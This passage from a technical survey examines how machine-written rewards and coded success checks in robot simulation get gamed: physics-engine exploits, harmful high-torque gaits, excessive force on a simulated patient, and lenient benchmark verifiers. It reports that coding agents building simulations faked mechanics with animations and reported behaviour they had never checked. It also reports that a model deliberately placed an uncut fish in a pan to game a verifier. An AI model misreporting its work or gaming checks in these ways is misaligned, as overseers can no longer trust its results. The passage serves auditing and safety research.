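and cuts it off at a maximum, where $q^*$ is the angle the policy asks for, $q$ the actual angle and $\dot q$ the joint's speed. Real motors produce less torque at high speed, heat up under load and respond late. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, a joint turning at 5 radians per second has moved almost 6 degrees before a new command takes effect. A policy that balances through a stream of tiny corrections may depend on having no delay, and one that strains at maximum torque for a whole episode depends on motors that never overheat.

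The starting state can also let the robot score well without learning the task. After each attempt the simulator resets the scene, often with some randomness, and it may place the cube slightly inside the table. The engine then throws the cube upwards in the first few steps, and the robot earns a reward for height without doing anything. Letting the scene settle before scoring begins would prevent this. Starting every attempt with the object in the same convenient spot can also cause a problem, because a fixed sequence of movements may then succeed without the policy responding to the object.

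### When a model writes only the reward

Eureka removes the simulator's internals from the code it shows GPT-4, partly so that the same prompt will work with other simulators. GPT-4 therefore writes the reward without seeing the time step, contact settings or motor model. It can still write a reward that gives physics exploits a lower score, for example by counting the cube's height only while both fingers touch it and it is moving slowly. But the prompt contains no information about what the simulator gets wrong, so nothing in particular would lead GPT-4 to add such conditions.

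Revising the reward is unlikely to help much here, because Eureka measures fitness in the same simulator it uses to train the policy, and a cube that leaps high enough also passes the success check. Reading the reward code won't reveal the leap, because the physics engine produces it.

Direct evidence of physics exploits under machine-written rewards is thin. The hide-and-seek agents and the creatures that used the floor had human-written rewards. The AnyTask robots that pushed objects instead of picking them up exploited a missing condition, and pushing works under ordinary physics. There seems to be no published count of how often policies trained on machine-written rewards depend on engine errors, or of whether they do so more often than policies trained on human-written ones. The argument that they would depend on engine errors more often is that many policies are trained and people watch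 few of them.

The method that produces the motion also affects the risk of exploiting the simulator's physics. *GenSim2* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write tasks with hinged objects, such as opening a box, for the SAPIEN simulator. It relied mainly on a motion planner, which works out a path for the robot's hand from marked points on the object. A planner has much less opportunity to find a flaw in the physics engine than a method that tries thousands of motions to see which earns the most reward. An error in the contact model will more often spoil the planner's attempt than help it. A policy trained on the planner's demonstrations and a limited set of real ones performed 20% better on real tasks than one trained on the real ones alone.

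### When a model writes the physics as well

In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had coding agents write entire simulations. Each agent, an instance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, researches an activity such as welding or pouring wine, designs a scene, and writes physics that existing engines lack, such as melting steel. The result, RoboWorld, has 25 simulations and 200 tasks. The agents used fine time steps where contact matters. The football simulation updates the robot's body 500 times a second and the ball's contact 20,000 times a second, and the fish-filleting simulation divides each millisecond into 100 steps.

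Simply asking the agents for a good simulation didn't work. They sometimes replaced missing mechanics with animations, adjusted parameters until the behaviour looked right, or reported behaviour they had never checked. Images of the scene can hide such faults because an object can be rendered without having any physical effect. Aggarwal and Welleck found colliders (the shapes an engine uses to detect contact) that appeared in the images and passed audits but did nothing. The agents' shared file of lessons now includes the rule that a component exists only once a physical test shows it acting on another body.

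Four audit agents check every simulation in each of three rounds, and the agent that built it repairs the faults they find. One auditor tries to break the simulation using only commands that the robot's interface accepts. It reads the code and searches for commands that produce infinite values, sudden gains of energy or impossible motion. Aggarwal and Welleck include this test because reinforcement learning optimises against the simulation, so a policy could learn any such exploit.

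The adversarial auditor found a real defect in about three quarters of the 25 simulations. In the football simulation, a ball pushed into the turf shot out at high speed without any contact from the robot. A reward for scoring goals could teach a robot to score by pressing the ball into the ground. In the ingredient-mixing simulation, lowering a bowl past the edge of the counter left the sauce floating at counter height. The builder repaired these defects in the next round, then replayed the auditor's commands to confirm each repair.

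Other audits found errors that appeared without anyone trying to trigger them. In a welding simulation, the physics engine moved a loose bracket while the heat model kept a copy at the starting position, so the robot could weld the bracket at a position it had already left. In a tilted pan, most of the sauce passed through the steel wall before reaching the rim.

The three-quarters figure describes exploits that were available before repair, found by an agent told to look for them. Aggarwal and Welleck don't report how many a policy would have found during ordinary training. A policy can't read the code, but it can try far more actions than an auditor, so the rate could be higher or lower. Replaying the auditor's commands shows that one route to a defect is closed, but a slightly different route might still work. The builders and auditors are also the same model, so they probably share blind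 spots.

There is some evidence that the physics is realistic. The agents compared simulated quantities with published measurements, and the simulated wine bottle empties at the same rate as a real one. In blind comparisons with earlier simulators of the same activities, RoboWorld won 76% on physics, though the judge was again Claude Opus 5.5. Accurate physics can be slow to simulate. The audit accepts a simulation that runs up to 200 times slower than real time, and at that speed an hour of practice would take more than eight days.

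As a deliberate approximation, RoboWorld advances physics only while a robot command runs. A model can take minutes to choose its next command while a falling object stays suspended in mid-air. This makes it possible to test slow models, but a strategy that needs long pauses between commands during a fall would fail on a real robot.

Aggarwal and Welleck then had three frontier models control the robots. None completed any of the 25 test tasks, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 32% of an easier set. In one football attempt, the model built its own simulation of the humanoid, found that the robot couldn't stay standing, and designed a kick that struck the ball as the robot fell. The ball went into the goal. Falling is physically possible, so this isn't a flaw in the engine. Whether it counts as gaming depends on whether the person who set the task wanted the robot on its feet afterwards.

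A different attempt was clearly aimed at the scoring. In the filleting task, the robot has to put the fish's frame (the skeleton left after filleting) in a separate pan from the fillets. Claude Opus 5.5 put the whole uncut fish in the pan because it expected the verifier (the success check, which also awards partial credit) to check only for the frame. The verifier measured what was physically in the pan, detected the fillet meat, and gave no reward.

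That verifier held up, but many first drafts hadn't. Aggarwal and Welleck had separate auditors test each verifier on constructed scenes, such as one the robot hadn't touched, and the auditors often found several faults. The barcode-scanning verifier mostly checked for mistakes, so a robot that left the shelf alone scored higher than one that had scanned some of the items. The football verifier rejected valid goals that went in close to a post.

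### The same tasks in four simulators and on real robots

The most direct test of simulated physics is to run the policy on a real robot. In *HARBOR*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) described a system of language-model agents that sets up a simulator, writes the task and reward, and trains the policy. They gave it four tasks in each of four simulators, then ran the resulting policies on real robot arms. Each entry below gives the success rate in simulation, then the number of successes in ten real attempts.

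| Task | IsaacLab | ManiSkill | Genesis | MJLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three cubes | 88.5%, 5 | 93.6%, 6 | 93.5%, 6 | 22.1%, 1 |
| Put a cube in a drawer | 93.9%, 6 | 64.8%, 4 | 78.1%, 4 | 12.2%, 0 |
| Lift a box with two arms | 100%, 8 | 100%, 8 | 94.4%, 8 | 100%, 2 |
| Grasp with a robot hand | 96.7%, 9 | 93.2%, 7 | 97.0%, 7 | 0%, 0 |

Across the four tasks, policies trained in MJLab succeeded in 3 of 40 real-world attempts, while those trained in each of the other simulators succeeded in 25 to 28 of 40. Li, Jin and colleagues attribute MJLab's weak results mainly to its physics. According to the system's logs, the agents struggled to find physics parameters in MJLab that gave stable control of the robot.

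This explains a failure to learn better than it explains an exploit. Three of the four MJLab policies were already poor in simulation, so their failure on the real robot is unsurprising. The fourth, for box lifting, never failed in simulation but succeeded in only 2 of 10 real attempts, while policies from the other simulators succeeded in 8. If two policies were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. The policy may have learned a grip that works only under MJLab's contact model, or the simulated box may have had the wrong friction. Li, Jin and colleagues don't describe how the policy failed, so the cause is unclear.

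Li, Jin and colleagues smoothed the policies' commands with a running average before sending them to the real robots, to reduce rapid fluctuations. This would have removed any fast vibration that a policy relied on. They also adjusted the simulators to match recorded movements of the real robots, and used domain randomization. Before any training, an automatic check sent random commands to the simulated arm and compared the position requested with the position reached. This check can expose a faulty controller, but not a flaw that appears only when the hand touches something.

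They also trained policies under rewards from Eureka and REvolve, but ran those policies only in IsaacLab's simulation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether one way of writing rewards leads to policies that depend more on the simulator.

### Running the policy in a second engine

A policy that depends on one engine's errors should do worse in an engine with different errors. To test this, an engineer rebuilds the robot and the scene in a second engine, runs the trained policy there without retraining it, and compares the success rates. HARBOR's experiment differed because it trained a new policy in each simulator.

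*LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for learning whole-body robot movements by imitation, includes software that runs this kind of check for two humanoid robots before a policy runs on the hardware. The check uses the same observation and control code as the robot, which rules out one common cause of differences between them. One policy later performed a 43-second whole-body movement on a real humanoid.

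*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes another use of two engines. A policy first learns a behaviour in IsaacLab, which has better tools for reinforcement learning. A new policy then learns to imitate that behaviour in MuJoCo, where the researchers had carefully matched the model to their robot. A movement that only IsaacLab allows should be hard to imitate in MuJoCo. But the second policy also learns from experience and could find new exploits in MuJoCo, so its success isn't a conclusive test of the first policy.

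HARBOR's worst results on real robots came from MJLab, which runs on a version of MuJoCo. The LocoMuJoCo humanoid was also trained on a version of MuJoCo, and its policies worked on hardware. This suggests that the settings mattered at least as much as the choice of engine.

Running a policy in a second physics engine is an imperfect test of whether it exploits the first. A policy that exploits nothing may fail in the second engine because someone entered a different friction value or converted the robot's joints wrongly. An exploit may also pass in both engines if they share the same simplification. If neither models heat in the motors, for example, a policy that would overheat them passes in both. Li, Luo and colleagues note in their survey of coding agents for the physical world that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation carries over to the real robot, so it's hard to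 know how well a pass in two simulators predicts success on the real robot.

Tests that take less work can catch some of the same faults. Domain randomization varies friction and mass, and a system named DrEureka has a language model choose the ranges. The randomization normally keeps one engine's contact calculation, so an exploit of that calculation may still work. Running the policy again with a smaller time step tests the calculation more directly. For the cube that gained 54% more energy from the table, a step one tenth as long reduced the gain to 0.4% at most, and a policy that relied on the bounce would start to fail. A smaller step won't add a missing motor delay, though, so a policy that relies on an instant response from the motors would still pass.

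## Gaits and motions that would damage robots or injure people

A policy can learn harmful motion even when the physics engine makes no error. A real robot could stamp its feet or slam a knee into its end stop as the simulated one does, but it would soon strip its gears or overheat its motors. Simulators normally do not model wear, heat or pain, so the policy is not penalized for causing them unless someone adds terms for them to the reward.

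### Why speed favours high torque and hard landings

Torque is the turning force that a motor applies to a joint. Suppose a leg has to swing through an angle $\theta$ in time $T$, starting and ending at rest. Ignoring gravity and friction, the motor needs a peak torque of at least

$$\tau = \frac{4I\theta}{T^2}$$

where $I$ is the leg's resistance to being turned. Halving the time therefore takes four times the torque. Heat builds up in a motor roughly with the square of torque, so the motor heats 16 times as fast, and each swing produces eight times as much heat. If the reward counts only speed, the best policy will use all the torque the simulated motor allows.

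Hard landings also save time and torque, because the ground stops the foot and the motors don't have to slow it first. The average force of the landing is $mv^2/2d$, where $m$ is the effective mass, $v$ is the landing speed and $d$ is the distance over which the foot and the ground give way. A lower leg that acts like a 1 kg mass and lands at 2 metres per second produces 200 newtons if the surfaces give by 10 millimetres, and 1,000 newtons if they give by 2 millimetres. The end stop of a joint can also stop a simulated knee without motor torque, since hitting the limit does no damage in the simulation.

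A reward for speed gives smooth and jittery policies nearly the same score. A leg is too heavy to follow a target angle that jumps back and forth dozens of times a second, so it moves almost as it would under the average target. On a real robot, though, the gearbox has to absorb every jump. The torque at a joint depends on the gap between the target angle and the actual one, so with a gain of 20 newton-metres per radian, a target that jumps by 0.5 radians changes the torque by 10 newton-metres at once.

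Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, extended their Eureka loop to policies for real robots, and they pointed out that the loop itself adds to the problem. One of their tasks is for a four-legged robot to run at 2 metres per second. The fitness for that task adds up the quantity

$$e^{-(v-2)^2/0.25}$$

over the episode, where $v$ is the forward speed, and it measures nothing else. Over-exerting the motors can often raise such a score, so the search tends to favour reward functions without safety terms.

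### Penalties for torque, jerk and impact

Engineers usually counter these motions by subtracting penalties from the reward, each with its own weight. In the table, $a_t$ is the policy's command at step $t$, $\tau_i$ the torque at joint $i$, $q_i$ its angle, $\dot q_i$ its speed, and $f_z$ the vertical force on a foot.

| Penalty | Typical formula | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | $\sum_i \tau_i^2$ | Motor heat |
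| Action rate | $\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2$ | Sudden changes of command |
| Action smoothness | $\lVert a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2}\rVert^2$ | Commands that switch back and forth |
| Torque rate | $\sum_i (\tau_{i,t} - \tau_{i,t-1})^2$ | Spikes in the motors and gears |
| Joint limits | $\sum_i \max(0,\, q_i - q_i^{\max}) + \max(0,\, q_i^{\min} - q_i)$ | Hitting the end stops |
| Energy | $\sum_i \lvert\tau_i \dot q_i\rvert$ | Wasted mechanical power |
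| Foot force | $\max(0,\, f_z - f_{\text{limit}})$ | Slamming the feet |

The torque and energy penalties overlap, but neither can replace the other. A robot holding a deep crouch uses no mechanical power because its joints aren't moving, but its motors still heat up.

Rewards for humanoid robots now routinely combine many of these terms. *MASH* (2025) includes terms for action smoothness and torque rate, partly to reduce spikes in the motors. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction* (2025) adds a foot-force term with a threshold of 500 newtons. *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction* (2025) combines five of the penalties in the table (torque, action smoothness, torque rate, joint limits and energy) on a full-sized robot.

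The weights look tiny because the quantities they multiply have different units. Ma and colleagues print the human-written reward they used for comparison on the running task, and nine of its twelve terms are penalties. The torque penalty has a weight of 0.000002, while running at exactly the right speed earns 0.02 per step. If each of the robot's 12 motors exerts 10 newton-metres, the torque penalty is 0.0024, about an eighth of the speed reward. At 20 newton-metres it is 0.0096, almost half.

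A policy trained with this kind of penalty will still make the penalized motion whenever the motion adds more reward than the penalty subtracts. In *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking* (2026), where a humanoid climbs onto boxes 75 centimetres high, the penalty subtracts 10 for each radian a joint goes past its limit, and matching the reference joint angles adds up to 2.5. Going 0.1 radians past a limit therefore subtracts 1, and the total reward still rises if the overshoot adds more than 1 to the tracking reward.

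### Penalties that stop the robot from moving

Heavy penalties can make standing still the best policy for a running robot, as they did for the arm with the cube. If the human-written running reward had only the two terms above, and the motors averaged 5 newton-metres when the robot stood and 20 when it ran, running would score 0.02 − 0.0096 = 0.0104 per step and standing would score −0.0006. With a torque weight ten times larger, running would score −0.076 and standing −0.006. A model without data on the robot's typical torques can easily get this weight wrong by a factor of ten.

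Even with the original weight, the robot may never discover that running gives a higher reward. The speed term in the human-written reward falls off so steeply that walking at 0.5 metres per second adds only 0.0000025. If walking raised the average torque from 5 to 10 newton-metres, the extra penalty would be 0.0018, about 700 times the gain.

Human designers get around this with a curriculum, which starts with a low target speed and raises it as the robot improves. When Ma and colleagues fixed the target at 2 metres per second, the robot made little progress in simulation with the human-written reward. They don't analyse why, but the steep speed term is a likely reason. GPT-4's speed term for the same task was $e^{-|v-2|}$, which gives 0.14 for standing and 0.22 for walking at 0.5 metres per second, so every increase in speed raises the reward noticeably.

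Because of these effects, Ma and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write the task and safety terms together rather than add safety terms to a finished Eureka reward. Adding them later would have required a person to choose the terms, and any term that outweighed the task would have made the robot too cautious.

### How the safety instruction changed the reward code

DrEureka starts with an ordinary Eureka search but uses a longer task description. The plain version specifies a reward that makes the robot run forward at exactly 2 metres per second. The added safety instruction states that the policy will control a real robot and should be steady, with little change between successive commands. It also specifies a level torso about 0.34 metres above the ground, smooth leg movements, and joints that stay away from their limits. Someone who knew the robot had to supply the torso height and the list of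 requirements.

Without the safety instruction, the search ended with this reward:

$$R = e^{-(v-2)^2/2} - 0.25\,|a_t - a_{t-1}| - 0.25\,\lVert\omega\rVert$$

Here $\omega$ is how fast the robot's body is turning. With the instruction, it ended with this one:

$$R = e^{-|v-2|}\; e^{-5|z-0.34|}\; e^{-5\lVert g-g^*\rVert}\; L\; e^{-0.1\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert}$$

The torso's height is $z$. The vector $g$ is the direction of gravity as the robot's body senses it, and $g^*$ is that direction when the body is level. The factor $L$ is 1 while every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise.

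The first reward already had a smoothness penalty, so the important additions were the terms for height, posture and joint limits. GPT-4 also multiplied the terms instead of adding them, because in a weighted sum the robot could make up for bad posture with speed. With multiplication, a torso 20 centimetres too low keeps only 37% of the reward at any speed, and one joint past its limit reduces the reward for that step to zero. The product is never negative, so the robot can't gain by falling early to escape penalties. However, $L$ doesn't distinguish a joint slightly over its limit from one far over it, so it doesn't indicate which way to correct.

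Neither reward contains a torque penalty, and the safety instruction didn't mention one. In a second task, a robot hand turns a cube in its palm. The human-written reward for this task penalizes torque and mechanical work, but GPT-4's reward penalizes neither. It also doesn't penalize jumpy commands, although the prompt specified a smooth policy. GPT-4's code defines a coefficient of −2.5 for an angular velocity penalty but never uses it.

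The instruction made a large difference on the four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1. With the policy trained without it, the simulated robot ran at 1.83 metres per second, dragging three feet and its hip on the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line, for a speed of 0.0. With the policy trained with the instruction, the robot ran at 1.70 metres per second in simulation and 1.21 in the real world, before any domain randomization.

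The fitness function would have ranked the wrong reward higher, because it gives 0.89 per step at a constant 1.83 metres per second and 0.70 at 1.70. The safety instruction worked by changing which rewards GPT-4 wrote. The search still compared them by speed alone, so it could have selected a harmful reward if GPT-4 had written one that scored higher.

### The physics prior and the randomization ranges

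Domain randomization varies friction, mass and motor strength during training, so a gait that works only at one exact setting scores badly. Someone has to choose how widely to vary these settings, and wide ranges can make a task impossible to learn.

In the second stage of DrEureka, a program tests the policy from the first stage, which was trained only with the simulator's default settings. The program varies one physical parameter at a time over a series of values and records the lowest and highest at which the policy still succeeds. Ma and colleagues call the result a reward-aware physics prior. In the third stage, GPT-4 receives these bounds, picks parameters to randomize, sets a range for each and explains each choice in a comment. The table shows one example for six of the 13 parameters.

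| Parameter | Values tried | Range the first policy tolerated | Range GPT-4 chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in centre of mass (m) | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Push to the body (m/s) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Change in gravity (m/s²) | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

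GPT-4 used general knowledge to narrow the ranges. For instance, it kept only the lower half of the range for restitution (bounciness) because the task isn't about bouncing. It explained the small changes in gravity as a way to simulate slight slopes.

The physics prior describes the conditions one policy can survive, which may differ from real-world conditions. Few real floors have a friction coefficient above about 1, so most of the friction range in the example is unrealistic. Testing one parameter at a time also misses combinations, such as weak motors and a heavy load. If the first policy exploited some feature of the default physics, it might tolerate only settings close to the default, and the prior would then confine later training to the settings where the exploit works. Ma and colleagues don't report such a case.

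### What happened on the real robot

GPT-4 wrote 16 sets of ranges, and Ma and colleagues trained policies on each with the same reward. They couldn't rank the policies in simulation because each had been trained in a different mix of conditions, so they ran them all on the real robot along a 5-metre track.

| Reward | Randomization | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-written | 1.32 | 4.17 |
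| GPT-4, no safety instruction | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4, safety instruction | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Same | Human-written | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| Same | Whole range from the prior | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| Same | GPT-4 with the prior, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Same | GPT-4 with the prior, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| Same | GPT-4 without the prior | 0.09 | 0.31 |

DrEureka's best policy beat the human design by 39%, but it was picked from 16 tried on the real robot, while the human design had one entry. DrEureka's average of 1.66 is a fairer comparison, and it is still higher than the human design's result. With the human-written randomization ranges, GPT-4's reward reached about the same speed as the human-written reward, so most of the gain seems to have come from the randomization.

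Without the physics prior, GPT-4 received only the parameter names and had to guess each one's scale. Of the 16 resulting policies, 15 moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately tripped the motors' power protection. Ma and colleagues counted the speed of those 15 as zero, which means that the remaining one ran at about 1.4 metres per second. When GPT-4 received the full list of values tried instead of the tolerated bounds, 15 of 16 policies were also dangerous.

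All of these policies used the reward written with the safety instruction, so a sensible reward wasn't enough to prevent dangerous motion. Domain randomization, the usual remedy for policies that fit one simulator too closely, can also teach a robot to use too much force. Ma and colleagues measured hip torque on the real robot and found that policies trained on the whole tolerated range used more torque than those trained on GPT-4's narrower ranges. They attribute this to the wide range of friction. A policy trained to cope with floors of extreme friction may learn to push hard on every floor.

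On the cube task, the best DrEureka policy turned the cube 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, compared with 3.24 for the human design, and neither dropped it. The average DrEureka policy turned it 4.67 radians and held it for 16.3 seconds. The results include no torque figures, so they don't show whether the hand worked its motors harder without the torque and work penalties.

### When a smoother policy scores higher

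Safety doesn't always reduce performance. Ma and colleagues also trained the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball. They prompted GPT-4 to penalize jittery or fast actions "that may burn out the motors", warned that torque values would be large, and suggested a weight near 0.00001. GPT-4's final reward penalized large commands and large changes in command, and didn't use torque.

Dividing the smoothness penalty in this task's training logs by its weight and by the episode length gives the average change in command per step, a rough measure of how jerky the policy was. In the first round this average rose from about 1.1 to 3.0 as the robot learned to stay on the ball. GPT-4 then raised the weight of the smoothness penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 and changed the height term. In the next round the average change in command ended at about 1.8, and the average task score over training rose from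 116 to 408.

Since GPT-4 changed two terms at once, the smoothness penalty may not have caused the improvement. It is a plausible cause on this task, though, because violent corrections tip the ball. But when the score is speed, high torque directly raises it, so a reward search that optimizes only the score may drop the penalties.

### A safety check before the robot moves

Ma and colleagues list as a limitation of DrEureka that it has no way to choose among policies before deployment, so their real robot had to try the dangerous ones. *AnyBipe* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that checks policies before deployment. The system has a language model write rewards for two-legged robots, trains the policies in one simulator, and runs the best of them in a second. While each policy runs, the system records torques, joint positions, contact forces and other data, and compares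 them with limits the user has written into a template.

The check has two levels. A policy fails the base level if the robot falls, hits itself, or exceeds its joint or torque limits. It gets a warning for high foot forces, rapidly changing commands, high total torque, or excessive tilt. Only policies that pass the base level can run on the real robot, where a person can stop the run. The system also tells the language model which failures occurred so that it can revise the reward.

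Yao and colleagues applied the check to 240 policies for each of three robots. Between 53% and 65% passed the base level, depending on the robot, and only 15% to 26% passed without a warning, even though the model's prompts included instructions to respect limits on torque, joints and contact force. This is some of the more direct evidence of how often machine-written rewards produce motion that an engineer wouldn't want on hardware. The failure rates overstate how often policies exploit their rewards, because a robot that never learned to walk also fails the check.

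They also compared the check's verdicts with their own judgment of each policy in simulation. At the base level, the check's precision was at least 94%, and it passed at least 96% of the policies they judged acceptable. The warning level was less reliable. For one humanoid, about one in six of the policies that the check passed without a warning looked unsafe to them. A person watching a simulation can't easily see torque or contact force, so the comparison probably misses some faults of that kind.

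AnyBipe controlled only one robot in the real world, a small two-legged machine with point feet, and its check for that robot omitted self-collision and foot force. The software could extract contacts only from the simulator MuJoCo, and this robot's second simulator was Gazebo. The two humanoids had the full check but were run only in simulation.

*STRIDE* (2025) applies a similar loop of reward writing and revision to humanoid sprinting in simulation, and likens the result to the dynamics of professional sprinters. Speed, torque and landing force are closely tied in sprinting, so measurements of torque and landing force would be better evidence that such a gait suits real hardware than its likeness to a human runner.

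### Force on a person

None of these penalties and checks measures harm to someone the robot touches. In one task from Assistax, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm helps a patient, the robot had to scratch an itch on the patient's arm. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that a policy from one of the automated reward searches earned at least 75% of the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The paper says this is enough to cause severe pain, citing the international technical specification for robots that work beside people.

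This is a single case, with no figures for how often such forces occurred or how long they lasted. The number also comes from a simulator, where a brief peak depends heavily on the time step and contact stiffness, so the force on a real arm might have been lower. But the reference reward gave the behaviour a high score even though that reward includes terms for contact force.

Adding up rewards over time may explain part of this. An Assistax episode lasts 1,000 steps. If the penalty is proportional to force, one step at 3,000 newtons is penalized as much as 1,000 steps at 3 newtons, which is a light touch. Squaring the force makes the penalty for the single blow 1,000 times as large as the total for the light touch, which is one reason to square torques and forces in a penalty. If the reward also stopped once the force passed a safe limit, the robot would receive no reward for the rest of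 the episode after such a blow.

Assistax includes a separate reward that represents a patient's preferences, and the policy scored poorly on it. A search that also selected on that reward, or that discarded any policy whose peak simulated force exceeded a limit, could have rejected this policy.

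## Success checks and benchmark scores that accept the wrong behaviour

In robot simulation, a policy's score is usually either its total reference reward or the share of its attempts that pass a success check. The reference reward and the success check are both programs, and either can give high marks to the wrong behaviour. For example, a reward search that ranked policies by the reference reward would not have ruled out the policy that pressed so hard on the patient's arm.

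### How a coded check reaches a verdict

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits the success checks in three collections of simulated robot-arm tasks. It divides a check into three steps, any of which can go wrong. The code measures quantities such as positions and contacts, tests conditions on them, and sets when the verdict becomes final.

One of the audited collections, RoboTwin 2.0, includes a task in which the robot must place an object on a stand. The check passes when the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the last command to each gripper was to open. It does not measure height or contact. Song and colleagues had the simulated robot carry a computer mouse over the stand and lift it, then commanded the gripper to open. The check passed on the next physics step, with the mouse 21 cm above the stand and the fingers still closed around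 it. The benchmark then ended the attempt and recorded a success.

The check in this example has two faults. Its position threshold ignores one dimension, and it treats a command to the fingers as their actual state. The second fault can also cause good attempts to be rejected. RoboTwin counts an object as released only if the command is above 0.8, so an attempt that left a cup standing on its coaster after the arm had moved away still failed because the command was 0.7.

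Even when a success threshold covers every dimension, its value can change which policy looks better. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an audit of seven simulation benchmarks, compared a robot policy with versions of it that run faster by approximating some of its computation. In a scanning task with a sideways tolerance of 25 mm, one of the faster versions succeeded 36% of the time and the original 31%. With a tolerance of 50 mm, the faster version succeeded 50% of the time and the original 58%.

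Contact checks can also work like distance thresholds. RoboTwin's check for ringing a bell passes on a contact point that the simulator can report while the gripper is still up to 2 cm away. When Song and colleagues required real contact, the success rate of a policy named X-VLA fell from 95% to 20%, and another policy's fell to zero. A third policy's success rate did not fall, so the task was still possible under the stricter check.

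Containment checks test whether one object is inside another, often using a rough approximation of the container's shape. RoboCasa365, a collection of kitchen tasks, counted a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside the cup, and fruit beside an overturned colander as in the colander. Many of its tasks share a few placement functions that test only contact and horizontal distance, so a function that is too lenient affects every task that uses it.

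A check that only tests whether an object is in a container also ignores how it got there. In a RoboTwin task, the robot has to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. Chen and colleagues found that in one attempt the robot knocked the bottle off the table without ever grasping it. The bottle rolled into the bin, and the attempt counted as a success. They measured that a dropped bottle takes about 250 milliseconds to fall in, so they required the gripper to have been above the bin during the 250 milliseconds before the bottle entered. With this condition, the success rate of the faster version of the policy fell from 28% to 22%, while the original policy stayed at 24%.

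The timing rule matters as much as the conditions. Let $c(s_t)$ be 1 if the conditions hold at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, in an attempt of $T$ steps. Three common rules are

$$\max_t c(s_t), \qquad c(s_T), \qquad \max_t \min_{0 \le k < h} c(s_{t+k})$$

The rule on the left passes an attempt if the conditions hold on at least one step. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses this rule on Meta-World, a standard set of robot-arm tasks. A cube that slides across its target without stopping would pass. The middle rule checks only the last step, which excludes the sliding cube but fails a robot that finishes the job and then bumps the cube. The rule on the right requires the conditions to hold for $h$ steps in a row.

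A success check that tests only a single step can accept a stack of blocks that is about to fall. Suppose a robot stacks three blocks, each 5 cm wide, and places each one 2 cm further to the right than the block below it. Each upper block's centre lies above the block beneath it, so a check that tests the blocks in pairs passes. But the joint centre of mass of the upper two blocks is 3 cm to the right of the bottom block's centre, and the bottom block extends only 2.5 cm, so the stack falls. Song and colleagues produced a stack of this kind in RoboTwin. The benchmark recorded a success, and the stack was falling within 60 milliseconds. Their repaired checks require the conditions to hold for one second.

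Ending the attempt at the first success also removes evidence that could settle doubtful cases. Song and colleagues took ten defects in which RoboTwin had recorded a success while the robot still held the object, then continued the simulation with the gripper commanded to open. The object ended up in the right place all ten times. A policy that was about to let go is therefore credited only slightly early, but the recording ends too soon to distinguish it from a policy that would never have let go and is credited for an unfinished task.

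### Why a search selects for a faulty check

A search drops a faulty reward when the resulting exploit lowers the fitness score. A faulty success check is worse because the exploit then raises the score, so the search keeps the reward that led to the exploit and prompts the model for variations of that reward.

Searching more widely makes this more likely. Suppose each candidate reward has a probability $p$ of training a policy that games the check. If the candidates are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ does so is

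$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each reward has a probability $p$ = 2% of allowing an exploit, the chance that at least one of the 80 rewards in a full Eureka run does so is about 80%. One is enough if the resulting policy scores higher than those that do the task, which often happens because the exploit tends to be easier. For example, stopping 2 cm above a bell takes less precision than pressing it. If the best policy that presses the bell rings it in 70% of attempts and a hovering policy passes the check in 95%, the search returns the hovering policy. The real probabilities are unknown, and candidates in later rounds are not independent, because the model writes them from the earlier winner, which spreads an exploit once the search has selected it.

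A policy is even more likely to exploit a flawed success check if the reward contains the check, as it does when a model adds a large bonus for success and copies the check's conditions. The learning algorithm then optimizes directly for passing the check, over millions of steps, instead of finding the flaw by accident while optimizing for something else. AnyTask encourages this copying by including the check in the prompt for the reward.

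A check that wrongly fails good attempts also harms the search. The search discards rewards whose policies did the task in an unexpected way and keeps those whose policies match some detail that the person who wrote the check had in mind. This is less dangerous than an exploit, but the score again measures agreement with the check's code, not success at the task.

### Defects in published benchmarks

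Song and colleagues built SimAudit to find both kinds of error. For each task, a language-model agent reads the instruction and the check's code and proposes up to four situations in which the check is likely to disagree with the instruction. It then writes a short program that creates each situation in the unmodified simulator and runs the original check on it. A separate model is given the check's verdict and pictures of the scene, but not the code, and decides whether the verdict is wrong.

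The agent proposed 568 situations across 142 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. The check returned the predicted verdict in 183 of them, and the review reduced these to 61 distinct defects in 49 of the tasks. Two human annotators confirmed all 61. Forty were false successes, in which the check passed an attempt that hadn't done the task, and 21 were false failures, in which it failed an attempt that had. In RoboCasa365, 17 of 18 defects were false successes, while in RoboDojo nine of 12 were false failures.

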